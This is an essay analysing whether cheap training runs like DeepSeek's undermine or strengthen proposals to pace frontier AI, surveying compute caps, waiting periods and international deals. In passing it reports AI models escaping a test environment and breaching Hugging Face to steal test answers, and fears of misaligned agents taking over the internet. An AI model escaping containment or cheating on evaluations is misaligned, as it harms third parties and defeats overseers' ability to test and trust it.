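# Cheap AI training runs and the case for pacing frontier AI development

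## What DeepSeek reported and what pacing would mean

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of a hedge fund, set up the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a language model called V3 and reported that the training run cost about $5.6 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In 2026 the heads and staff of several leading American labs began to call for ways to slow the development of the most capable AI. They call this "pacing the frontier".

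Cheap training runs complicate the case for pacing. If a fairly small lab can train a strong model for a few million dollars, slowing the big labs may achieve little. Or the low cost may be a reason to slow down, since more people will soon be able to build dangerous systems. Or the low cost may matter less than it seems to. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of how labs build models and what advocates of pacing have proposed.

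### How labs train a language model

A large language model predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the lab feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the true next token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning.

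Researchers track progress by measuring perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity have tended to be more capable at tasks of all kinds.

Post-training comes next. The lab trains the model on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. After post-training, the model responds to users' requests, which is called inference.

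All of this consumes compute, meaning computing power. People count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula covers only one run, so it leaves out research compute, which a lab uses for experiments to find out which design, data and settings are worth a full run.

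A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer can't take it back. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It often costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but someone must already have built the stronger model.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, with open weights and a detailed technical report. In the company's own tests, V3 scored about level with the best general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. The $5.6 million figure comes from that report and covers only chip time for the final training run.

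The attention came a month later, when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pretrained base, largely on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. R1 wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from a few months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights too. It also distilled R1 into six smaller models by training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to generate.

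On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company. Much of the press coverage gave the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had reported it for V3. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but people still cite the figure to suggest that frontier AI (models at or near the highest general capability reached so far) might be cheap.

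### The calls for pacing

The push to slow down grew out of the labs' measurements of how much of their own work AI was doing, and had little to do with DeepSeek. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Perhaps better evidence comes from a narrower test, in which Claude was given code that trains a small model and told to make it run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. Claude managed about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026.

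Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. Anthropic said this had not happened and might never happen. Still, Scientific American reported, the company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A lab in a race has little use for that option unless it can verify that its rivals are slowing too.

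In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Other labs, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July. Reuters counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and named two supporting nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. By 2 August, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324. Senior leaders signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios'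 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Despite the number of signatories, their request is modest and only one sentence long. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing "automated AI development". They don't ask any company to slow down now, propose a speed, a threshold or a date, or describe what the tools would be. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said that they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party holding everyone to the same rules. According to the statement, no such arrangement exists because every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down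 alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) points out that in January he had called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. One reason he gave for pacing was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm of stronger AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

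His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments; Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks labs had no good way to use extra time from a slowdown in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

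*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a pacing rule. Only the speed limit and the pacing rule would slow development directly. The other three would mostly provide the information needed to tell whether a slowdown was happening. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

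Anthropic also immediately adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes Anthropic's much shorter wait to pressure from investors and the AI race. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

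### Four ways to slow down

By November, many influential people favoured pacing, but it was quite unclear whether they meant the same thing by it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means" and that opponents and supporters were both arguing about imaginary versions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a usable definition, which is intervening to delay the development of AIs of a given capability level. A pause is the extreme case. The concrete proposals differ mainly in which part of the development process they restrict.

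The simplest way to pace development is to cap the size of training runs. Regulators already use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers take on extra safety duties. V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below it. A cap would prohibit training runs above such a threshold. Pachocki has proposed limiting the result of pretraining instead of its size. Labs would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but they worry that labs could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so have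 high perplexity, but could still be extremely capable.

A more basic difficulty with acting only on the big run is that research continues in the meantime. After Anthropic's six-week delay, the run that starts in January will benefit from whatever the company's researchers have learned since November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much more drastic slowdown than Amodei does. Most of the available estimates of how much delay each proposal would produce come from this group's model and have wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing proposals than for predicting dates.

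A cap on research compute would limit the experiments themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) starts with an illustrative lab that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The proposed scheme would cut the share for capabilities to about 19%, raise the share for customers to 51%, and give more to safety work. Labs would report how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase of AI improving AI, by about a year.

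This approach is attractive because the chips keep earning money, but it is hard to tell one kind of work from another, since a lab could label almost anything safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to address this by requiring publication. Under its sample rule, a lab would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. If a lab passed off capabilities work as safety research, all its competitors could read what it discovered. Other loopholes would still need to be closed, such as paying an outside company to generate training data.

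Waiting periods stop a lab from using its newest model to help develop the next one, but they don't directly restrict training or experiments. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security teams can use the new model immediately, as Parekh notes, while research aimed at greater capability must use older models. The AI Futures Project would prefer something like nine months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration.

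The waiting period is clever because it slows a lab more when AI contributes more to AI research, which is when advocates of pacing want a delay. If AI contributes little, a lab loses very little by having to use an older model, so a sceptic about recursive self-improvement has less reason to object to this rule than to a flat cap. Somebody would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and Lifland argues that a waiting period needs verified reports on compute just as a compute cap does, because a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

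Finally, a government could block models that lack adequate safeguards. Under Amodei's fifth principle, once a model crosses certain capability thresholds, the developer may not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. A lab that solves its safety problems quickly can therefore move quickly, which is how most people would ideally want a rule to work.

But it requires assessors to make difficult judgments about risk. The AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run version the best of the options, gives an example in which outside assessors limit each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies running at that level for 18 months would accumulate a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It isn't clear that anyone can tell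 a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one, especially with a company pressing for the lower number. Counting chips to enforce a compute cap is easier. Lifland, who supports giving governments the power to block models, still prefers compute caps for now.

### Need, feasibility and price

People who argue about "the case for pacing" are often answering different questions. The first is whether slowing down is desirable at all, and by how much. Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind concern this question, as does his main disagreement with Lifland, who thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei hopes that one or two would achieve a great deal. The second is whether a slowdown can be made to hold once somebody has an incentive to cheat or stay outside it. The July statement is almost entirely about this. The third is how much slowing down would hurt those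 who do it, through lost revenue, delayed benefits and lost position. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China, so even a six-week delay is a noticeable sacrifice.

Cheap training can make pacing more necessary but less feasible. Suppose that a lab outside any agreement works out how to reproduce last year's best model for $5 million, and that the model is good at breaking into computer networks. Pacing becomes more necessary because many more groups can afford such a model and defenders have less time to prepare. It becomes less feasible because a run that small is easy to hide. How much of their lead the leaders give up by waiting depends on how the lab did it. If it found the method by itself, every month that the leaders wait brings it a month closer to them. If it distilled the leaders'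 models, it can't get far ahead of what they release, so it slows down when they do.

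## The view that cheap training defeats pacing

Some opponents of pacing think that an agreement would slow down only the labs that sign it. If training gets cheap enough, labs that don't sign will build the same models anyway. In its fullest form the argument has four premises:

1. The cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.
2. Labs outside an agreement can therefore reach that level, somewhat later than the leaders and for much less money.
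3. Labs that hold back therefore lose revenue and position without keeping the capability from the world.
4. Some of the labs outside the agreement publish their weights, and nobody can recall published weights.

Few opponents make this whole argument. Most prominent opponents, including the American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026, talk about rivalry with China and hardly mention the cost of training. These are separate arguments. If a frontier training run were always going to cost $10 billion, a small lab could never afford one, and the argument from cheap training would fail. But the Chinese government could still pay for one, so people worried about China would have no reason to change their minds.

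### Arguments from low cost

The argument that relies most on cost is mainly about profits. According to the Vox article *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), investors expected the enormous cost of building frontier models to protect the leading labs from competition. Then, within two months, Chinese companies released three models that were nearly as powerful and far cheaper. If cheaper newcomers can regularly overtake the leaders, no company can easily keep the technology or its profits to itself.

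A training cost that keeps out competitors also keeps out labs that would ignore a pacing agreement. As that cost falls, more of those labs can enter.

But "cheap" in these discussions usually means cheap to use. In Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), for example, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an index of general capability and cost 60% less per task. A price that low can come from a small, efficient model or from thin margins, and neither is much evidence of what the training cost. The Vox article itself puts the initial training of a new Claude model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Low prices are decent evidence that many people will be able to use strong models, but weaker evidence that many labs will be able to train them.

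The argument also requires outsiders who can do the work themselves, because labs that only distil the leaders' models slow down when the leaders do. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* offers some support on this point. It concedes that distillation is a real problem, but takes the narrow gap between the leaders and Kimi K3, a model the Beijing lab Moonshot released in July 2026, as a sign that Chinese labs have a lot of talent and resources of their own.

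The premise about published weights is the easiest to defend. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that Amodei's plan relies on every model having an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model. Leavy cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Many of those are probably repeated or automated, but even a tiny fraction would be too many copies to track down.

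Open weights also make the argument less dependent on cheap training. Anyone can download a published model without paying to train it, so a single lab could defeat pacing if it could afford to train a dangerous model and was willing to publish it. Once published, the model can't be recalled, whether it cost $5 million or $500 million to train. Cheap training mainly increases the number of labs that could publish such a model.

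### Arguments from rivalry

The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, used the model to argue against regulation. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he found it "concerning" that a Chinese model had topped a public ranking for front-end coding for the first time. Meanwhile, he wrote, America was hampering itself by banning new data centres and considering federal approval of models before release. He warned that other countries would ignore American rules.

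Sacks based his argument on K3's test results and China's refusal to follow American rules, not on K3's training cost. He was writing eleven days before the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, so he was attacking approval of releases rather than pacing as such. Axios added that American regulators have no direct control over what weights a Chinese lab publishes.

Sacks answered Amodei differently in September. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he told the heads of the labs that they were the ones setting the pace, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. This is hard to reconcile with the futility argument, because if outsiders would build it regardless, an agreement among American labs wouldn't prevent it. Perhaps Sacks only meant to expose the labs as insincere, in which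 case he wasn't addressing whether pacing could work.

When the July statement appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the statement partly concedes this when it mentions competitive pressure. A Chinese lab that could catch up during an American slowdown would have an incentive to do so at almost any training cost it could afford.

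After Amodei's September essay, American officials gave much the same reason for refusing to slow down. On 13 September, the day after it appeared, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures without losing the American edge. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters reports that Johnson ruled out a moratorium on 15 September, saying it would hand the advantage to China and that companies could regulate themselves, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said labs should be accountable for what they make but America had to stay ahead.

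Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House, instead called for decisive action to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson proposed concrete steps.

Most of these officials seem to think that restraint means giving up a lot. They might be wrong even if China never slows down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that losing a few months of research would therefore hurt it little. Officials who argue from rivalry need to answer this argument, and saying that China won't wait doesn't answer it.

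### Objections to slowing down at all

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is probably the best-known business leader to oppose pacing, though he thinks it is unnecessary rather than futile. On 15 September he spoke at a conference in San Francisco where Amodei had just made the case for slowing down. He said, "We don’t need any new laws," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

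Jeong (2026), in *AI 속도 조절 vs 기술로 해결*, a Korean report of the same event, gives more of Huang's reasoning. Huang called safety the top priority, but said it is an engineering problem that doesn't require developers to slow down. He argued that companies can manage the risks with good enough testing, and can hold back any product they haven't shown to be safe.

Days later, Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that in August he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. None of this depends on what training costs. His argument also seems a poor answer to the Hugging Face breach, since those models escaped during a test, before there was any product to hold back.

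Chinese officials and experts have mostly objected that a slowdown would be undesirable or unfair. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded to the September calls by warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, thought American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yuhua (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argued that if China joins a joint slowdown, American standards for testing models and monitoring compute could limit how fast it catches up, and if it declines, it takes the blame for refusing to keep AI safe.

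‘Speed up their pace’ (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, said Chinese labs should build faster because they could not yet perceive the risks that American labs were reporting. If he is right about the labs, they may become more cautious as their models improve, but by then they would already have the more capable models.

The most detailed rejection came on 2 December, at a Hong Kong forum hosted by three universities. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder it "because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed of development,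 and recommended civil aviation's approach of setting strict safety requirements without slowing innovation.

Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Amodei is worried about roughly the same systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, doubted that companies would know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, a rule that applies only to such systems may take effect too late. These speakers advise the government and don't speak for it, but they suggest that Beijing would be more open to restrictions on particular systems than to a general slowdown.

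### With China or without it

The futility argument has a strong version, that pacing can't work no matter who joins, and a weak version, that it can't work unless China and the developers of open-weight models take part. People often defend the weak version and then conclude that pacing can't work at all.

Rivalry with China can support only the weak version, because a verified agreement with China would remove the problem. The strong version depends on training being cheap, because the price roughly determines how many parties have to agree. If a dangerous model costs billions of dollars, a few governments can together supervise everyone able to build one. If it costs $5 million, thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could build it elsewhere even after the United States and China had signed an agreement.

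Many supporters of pacing accept the weak version and treat it as a description of the work that remains. Amodei has called the possibility that China won't slow down the "toughest dilemma" facing his proposal. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI, wants the two countries to slow down together. The economics blogger Noah Smith supports the safety campaign but argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that it must also make China "properly scared."

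The prospects for that work are poor but not hopeless. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. President Xi Jinping had just urged countries to embrace open-source AI, and China had launched its own international AI organisation, whose 29 founding members included no major Western democracy. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 agreement on AI safety, and joined safety talks with Washington.

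Chinese developers must also pass a government review before releasing a model. Beijing could presumably use that review to stop a lab from publishing dangerous weights, so an agreement with China might cover many of the leading open-weight developers too.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. In mid-November, Liu and Widder (2026) wrote in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that the two were expected to continue their dialogue on AI in Shenzhen that week. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks significant cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

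### A cheap level and a cheap frontier

The argument also has a gap, because its first premise is about a fixed level of capability, such as what today's best model can do, while its conclusion is often about the frontier, which moves. A phone can now outperform a supercomputer from the mid-1990s, but the best supercomputers still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A little arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that leaders first reach some level with a run that costs C, that the cost of reaching that level then falls by a factor of r each year, and that an outside lab can spend B. The outsider has to wait

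t = log(C / B) / log(r) years

before it can afford the same capability. If C is $100 million, B is $5 million and r is 3, it waits about 2.7 years. If the leaders meanwhile triple their spending every year, a frontier run costs $2 billion by the time the outsider catches up with the old level. Every fixed level has become cheaper while the frontier has become twenty times as expensive. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out everything a lab spends besides the run itself.

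If the leaders stop completely, though, the frontier becomes a fixed level, and outsiders will eventually reach it. The argument therefore works much better against a long pause than against a short delay. In the example, a lab with $5 million couldn't catch up in the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain, but a lab with $50 million could do so in under eight months. Over the periods advocates of pacing have in mind, the outsiders that matter most are probably large, well-funded companies, which brings the argument back to China. The calculation also assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate when the leaders slow down, but they may not if outsiders learn a lot from the leaders.

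The best reply is that outsiders may not need to reach the frontier to be dangerous. Suppose a model of a certain strength would let a small criminal group shut down a hospital's computers, whether or not better models exist elsewhere. If the leading developers passed that level last year, outsiders are already on their way to it, and stopping the leaders now would do little to delay them.

I think this reply succeeds for dangers that come from people misusing a fixed capability. It is less convincing for AI speeding up its own development, the danger that did most to start the calls for pacing. That speedup probably requires the strongest models and enough chips to run many copies and experiments, and a lab that can barely afford last year's model has neither. Even for misuse, the premise that restraint fails to keep a capability "from the world" leaves out the value of delay. If leaders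 slow down before reaching a dangerous level, and outsiders would take another 2.7 years to get there on their own, the hospital has up to 2.7 years to fix its computers.

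## The view that cheap training makes pacing more urgent

Some people think falling training costs make it more urgent to pace frontier AI development, since a slowdown that is possible today may be impossible in a few years.

That argument, which concerns how long pacing will remain feasible, is one of three separate arguments for pacing based on cheap or efficient training. The second is that efficient training brings dangerous models sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. The third is that slowing down sacrifices little if labs can build useful models without enormous training runs. This third argument makes pacing more attractive rather than more urgent, and it is hard to reconcile with the first.

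### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that see no need to restrain AI today could still do so if they changed their minds. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but his question should also interest people who would never support one.

He argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few. A government can therefore stop a dangerous model fairly easily before it exists, but only with great difficulty afterwards. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy survives. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, which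 fits on a portable drive.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. So a model that automates AI research could qualify even if it seemed otherwise harmless.

To keep such models from being trained, he relies on a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and let rival countries check all of this. People could keep using existing models.

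Limits on training compute work only if dangerous models need large clusters and everything a lab can train below the threshold is safe. Efficiency gains threaten both conditions. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a permitted run eventually becomes large enough to produce one, so governments have to lower the threshold. Later, a cluster too small to monitor becomes large enough. If a single consumer graphics card were ever sufficient, the limits would be useless.

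Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous run now needs 100 times as much compute as anyone could use unnoticed, that margin would last about four years at the slowest rate and just over a year at the fastest.

Other trends make this worse. Smugglers move chips to places where governments can't count them, and researchers keep publishing better ways to spread one training run across many small clusters. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how easily each could be reversed. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but he rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread.

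He also thinks that governments won't notice when they pass the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before a lab trains it. So governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late.

That reasoning would justify almost any precaution if precautions had no drawbacks, so its strength depends largely on what Barnett wants governments to do now. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing devices that can monitor what chips are doing, requiring labs to report their models' capabilities, and talking to China. None of these measures stops a training run, so even someone who sees only a small chance of ever wanting a slowdown might reasonably support them.

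The main objection is that if Washington and Beijing won't accept a slowdown now, telling them that it will be harder in 2029 doesn't help much. Barnett mostly concedes this, and thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections today. But he replies that they may accept them once they believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, yet they agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties.

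START is good evidence that hostile governments can agree to inspections, but weaker evidence that inspections would be enough for AI. The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, and missile inspectors didn't have to deal with factories shrinking at that rate.

Barnett's answer to that problem is to restrict research as well as compute. He thinks some restrictions on research are probably necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. One way to enforce them would be to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can push the frontier forward, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But this monitoring would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

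The argument strongly supports cheap preparations. But a long slowdown would require restricting research itself, which is much more than most advocates of pacing have asked for. Neither the July statement nor Amodei's waiting period would restrict research.

### Less time to prepare

Efficiency gains also help the labs with the largest clusters. If a new method achieves the same result with a fifth of the compute, a lab with 100,000 chips can train a model that would previously have needed 500,000. Capability depends roughly on "effective compute", which is the amount of physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses it.

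Suppose that a dangerous model would take G times as much effective compute as labs use today. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of r, the model arrives in

t = log(G) / (log(g) + log(r)) years.

If G is 1,000 and g is 4, the dangerous model is five years away without any efficiency gains. It is 2.8 years away if efficiency triples every year, and 1.9 years away if efficiency grows tenfold a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a discovery that makes small models cheap can also make dangerous ones arrive sooner.

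Whether this matters depends on how much time safety work needs. Efficiency gains speed up some of that work too, because safety researchers run experiments and can learn more from stronger models. If safety work sped up as much as AI development, getting stronger models earlier would do little harm.

Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project doesn't expect anyone to find out within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping to do the research. The group therefore calls for many years of slowdown.

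The United States can't get that much time by acting alone. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead over China was roughly four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. So a domestic slowdown could add about a year, while an international agreement could add years and potentially decades.

The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group wants American labs to resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

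This is a stronger position than the group took in August, when its members disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought it clearly good, and others thought it neutral or only slightly good. But they agreed that it should start by roughly the time when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when that would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030.

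The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

Letting others catch up may be necessary to get China to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But a deal that lets China catch up would end America's lead, which the officials who rejected a slowdown most wanted to keep. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the disadvantages of their own treaty.

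The pause also uses up time that the fallback plan would need. If China would take a year to catch up with American labs that had paused, six months of failed negotiations would leave those labs with perhaps half as much time to go slowly afterwards. The group's estimate of a year already allows for any slowing effect of an American pause on Chinese labs.

Very little of this argument depends on DeepSeek. The group's main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, and cheap training only shortens the time left to prepare for it. People such as Huang think companies can already manage the risks with good testing, so the possibility that dangerous models might arrive in two years instead of three gives them no particular reason to change their minds.

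Faster progress also increases the reward for breaking a slowdown agreement. Under a slowdown, labs would use most of their chips to serve customers or do safety research. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a country that broke the agreement after five years could get about 240 times as much effective compute from the same chips as it could at the start. The AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder" because they could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

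Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to deter each side from breaking the deal by making it expect to lose its own AI chips if it does. This resembles nuclear deterrence and requires leaders to credibly threaten to attack data centres over a violation that might be ambiguous.

The researcher Tom Davidson has criticized *AI 2040* on the grounds that it would accumulate too much tinder. In response, Larsen (2026) mentions in *Plan A* that governments could limit the supply of compute and rely less on controlling algorithms. A cheater would then have fewer chips to redirect, and Larsen thinks such a limit would be easier to enforce.

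However, the faster efficiency improves, the less time a limit on chips adds. In the example above, freezing physical compute delays the dangerous model by about three and a half years if efficiency triples each year, but by only about one year if it increases tenfold each year. I think this is the hardest problem for the less-time argument. Efficiency gains make extra time more valuable, but they also shorten the delay from limiting chips, the restriction that is easiest to check. The slowdown therefore has to reduce efficiency gains too, which is why the group's domestic proposals limit research compute as well as large training runs.

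### A lower price for restraint

After R1 appeared, some commentators concluded that the leading labs had been wasting money. Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, told Hendrix (2025) in *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* that the industry had adopted a dogma of relentless scaling for commercial rather than scientific reasons. In the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025), she argued that DeepSeek had shown progress doesn't require extraordinary sums.

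One could argue for pacing on the grounds that banning the largest training runs gives up very little if labs can provide most of what people want from AI without them.

Hao doesn't draw that conclusion. She wanted American labs to invest more in efficiency, and she wanted lawmakers to protect personal data, make companies disclose their training data, and regulate the size, energy and water use of data centres. She also hoped that DeepSeek would encourage more companies to enter the field, which is not a call to slow it down. She comes closest when she claims that the "what about China" argument no longer held, since a Chinese company had done well despite having fewer chips. If that is right, a country could adopt restrictions without necessarily losing its place in the race. But she was defending rules on privacy and data centres, not a limit on what models can do.

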